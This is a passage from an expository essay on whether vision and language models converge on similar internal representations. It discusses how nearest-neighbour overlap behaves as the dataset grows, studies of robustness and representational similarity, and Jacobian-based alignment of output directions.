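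Broad categories may explain much of the mKNN result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what representations converge to. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence is much weaker. In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it, so two models can share neighbours even if they agree only on the general subject.

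To test this, Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between image and text models also stayed stable, as we would expect if they agreed mainly on broad groups.

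A score of 0.135 requires little agreement. Suppose two models sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 14 equal groups, and each input's 10 nearest neighbours are otherwise random members of its group. Each group has about 73 members, so mKNN would be about 10/72, or 0.14. But among 15 million inputs, the same 14 groups would give an overlap of only about 0.00001. An overlap of 0.008 would take around 12,000 groups, so the models must share more than 14. Their agreement is coarser than that between two vision models, but it extends beyond a handful of subjects.

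Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models and is much weaker in a collection of a million images. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced detailed agreement within categories. They argue that local similarity, which survives calibration, and global similarity, which loses its trend, both reflect the same coarse overlap. Shuffling captions only among images of the same category would test this, since any advantage the correct pairing kept over the shuffled ones would have to come from finer detail.

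Shuffling also does not show what later layers use. If two networks encode the background colour of an image in the same way, the correct pairing will score higher than random ones even if neither network's output depends on that colour.

### Similar activations and different predictions

Calibration changed the apparent trend for some measures but not others. In a similar check, several measures supported an earlier claim about convergence in robust networks, which are trained to resist adversarial examples. Using CKA, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found that these networks have very similar representations even if their architectures differ. If so, findings about one robust network might apply to the rest.

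Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested whether this result depended on CKA. They added Procrustes distance, the Jaccard version of nearest-neighbour overlap, and a measure that compares the topology of two representations. For networks trained on ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, so the finding is unlikely to be peculiar to CKA. However, all four ignore shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, so they could fail to detect the same differences.

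The choice of data mattered more. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness when the networks processed ordinary photographs. Testing many measures on ImageNet alone would have made the result seem more general than it is.

Similar representations also did not lead to similar predictions. As robustness increased, the ImageNet networks' predictions for the same photograph matched less often. For the most robust networks, three of the four measures gave higher similarity on images that two networks classified differently than on images they classified the same way. Klabunde and colleagues traced the mismatch to the final classification layer. When they replaced this layer in each network with a newly trained one, the predictions of most pairs matched more often. The activations could therefore support similar predictions,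 but the original final layers used them differently.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) compares activations by their effect on a model's output instead of their position. At a chosen layer of a language model, it assigns each word the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. For an image classifier, it does the same for each class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. In an image generator, adding a word's rotated vector to the text input changed the object in the picture.

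This evidence bears more directly on computation than any of the scores above, because the directions depend on the weights of later layers. Testing on words left out of the fitting also guards against a rotation flexible enough to match noise. Because a rotation preserves every distance and angle, the result suggests that vision and language models share more than neighbours in how their activations affect the output. However, the result concerns directions for individual words and classes. Two models could share all of those directions while using different features of an image or a text to select which word to produce.
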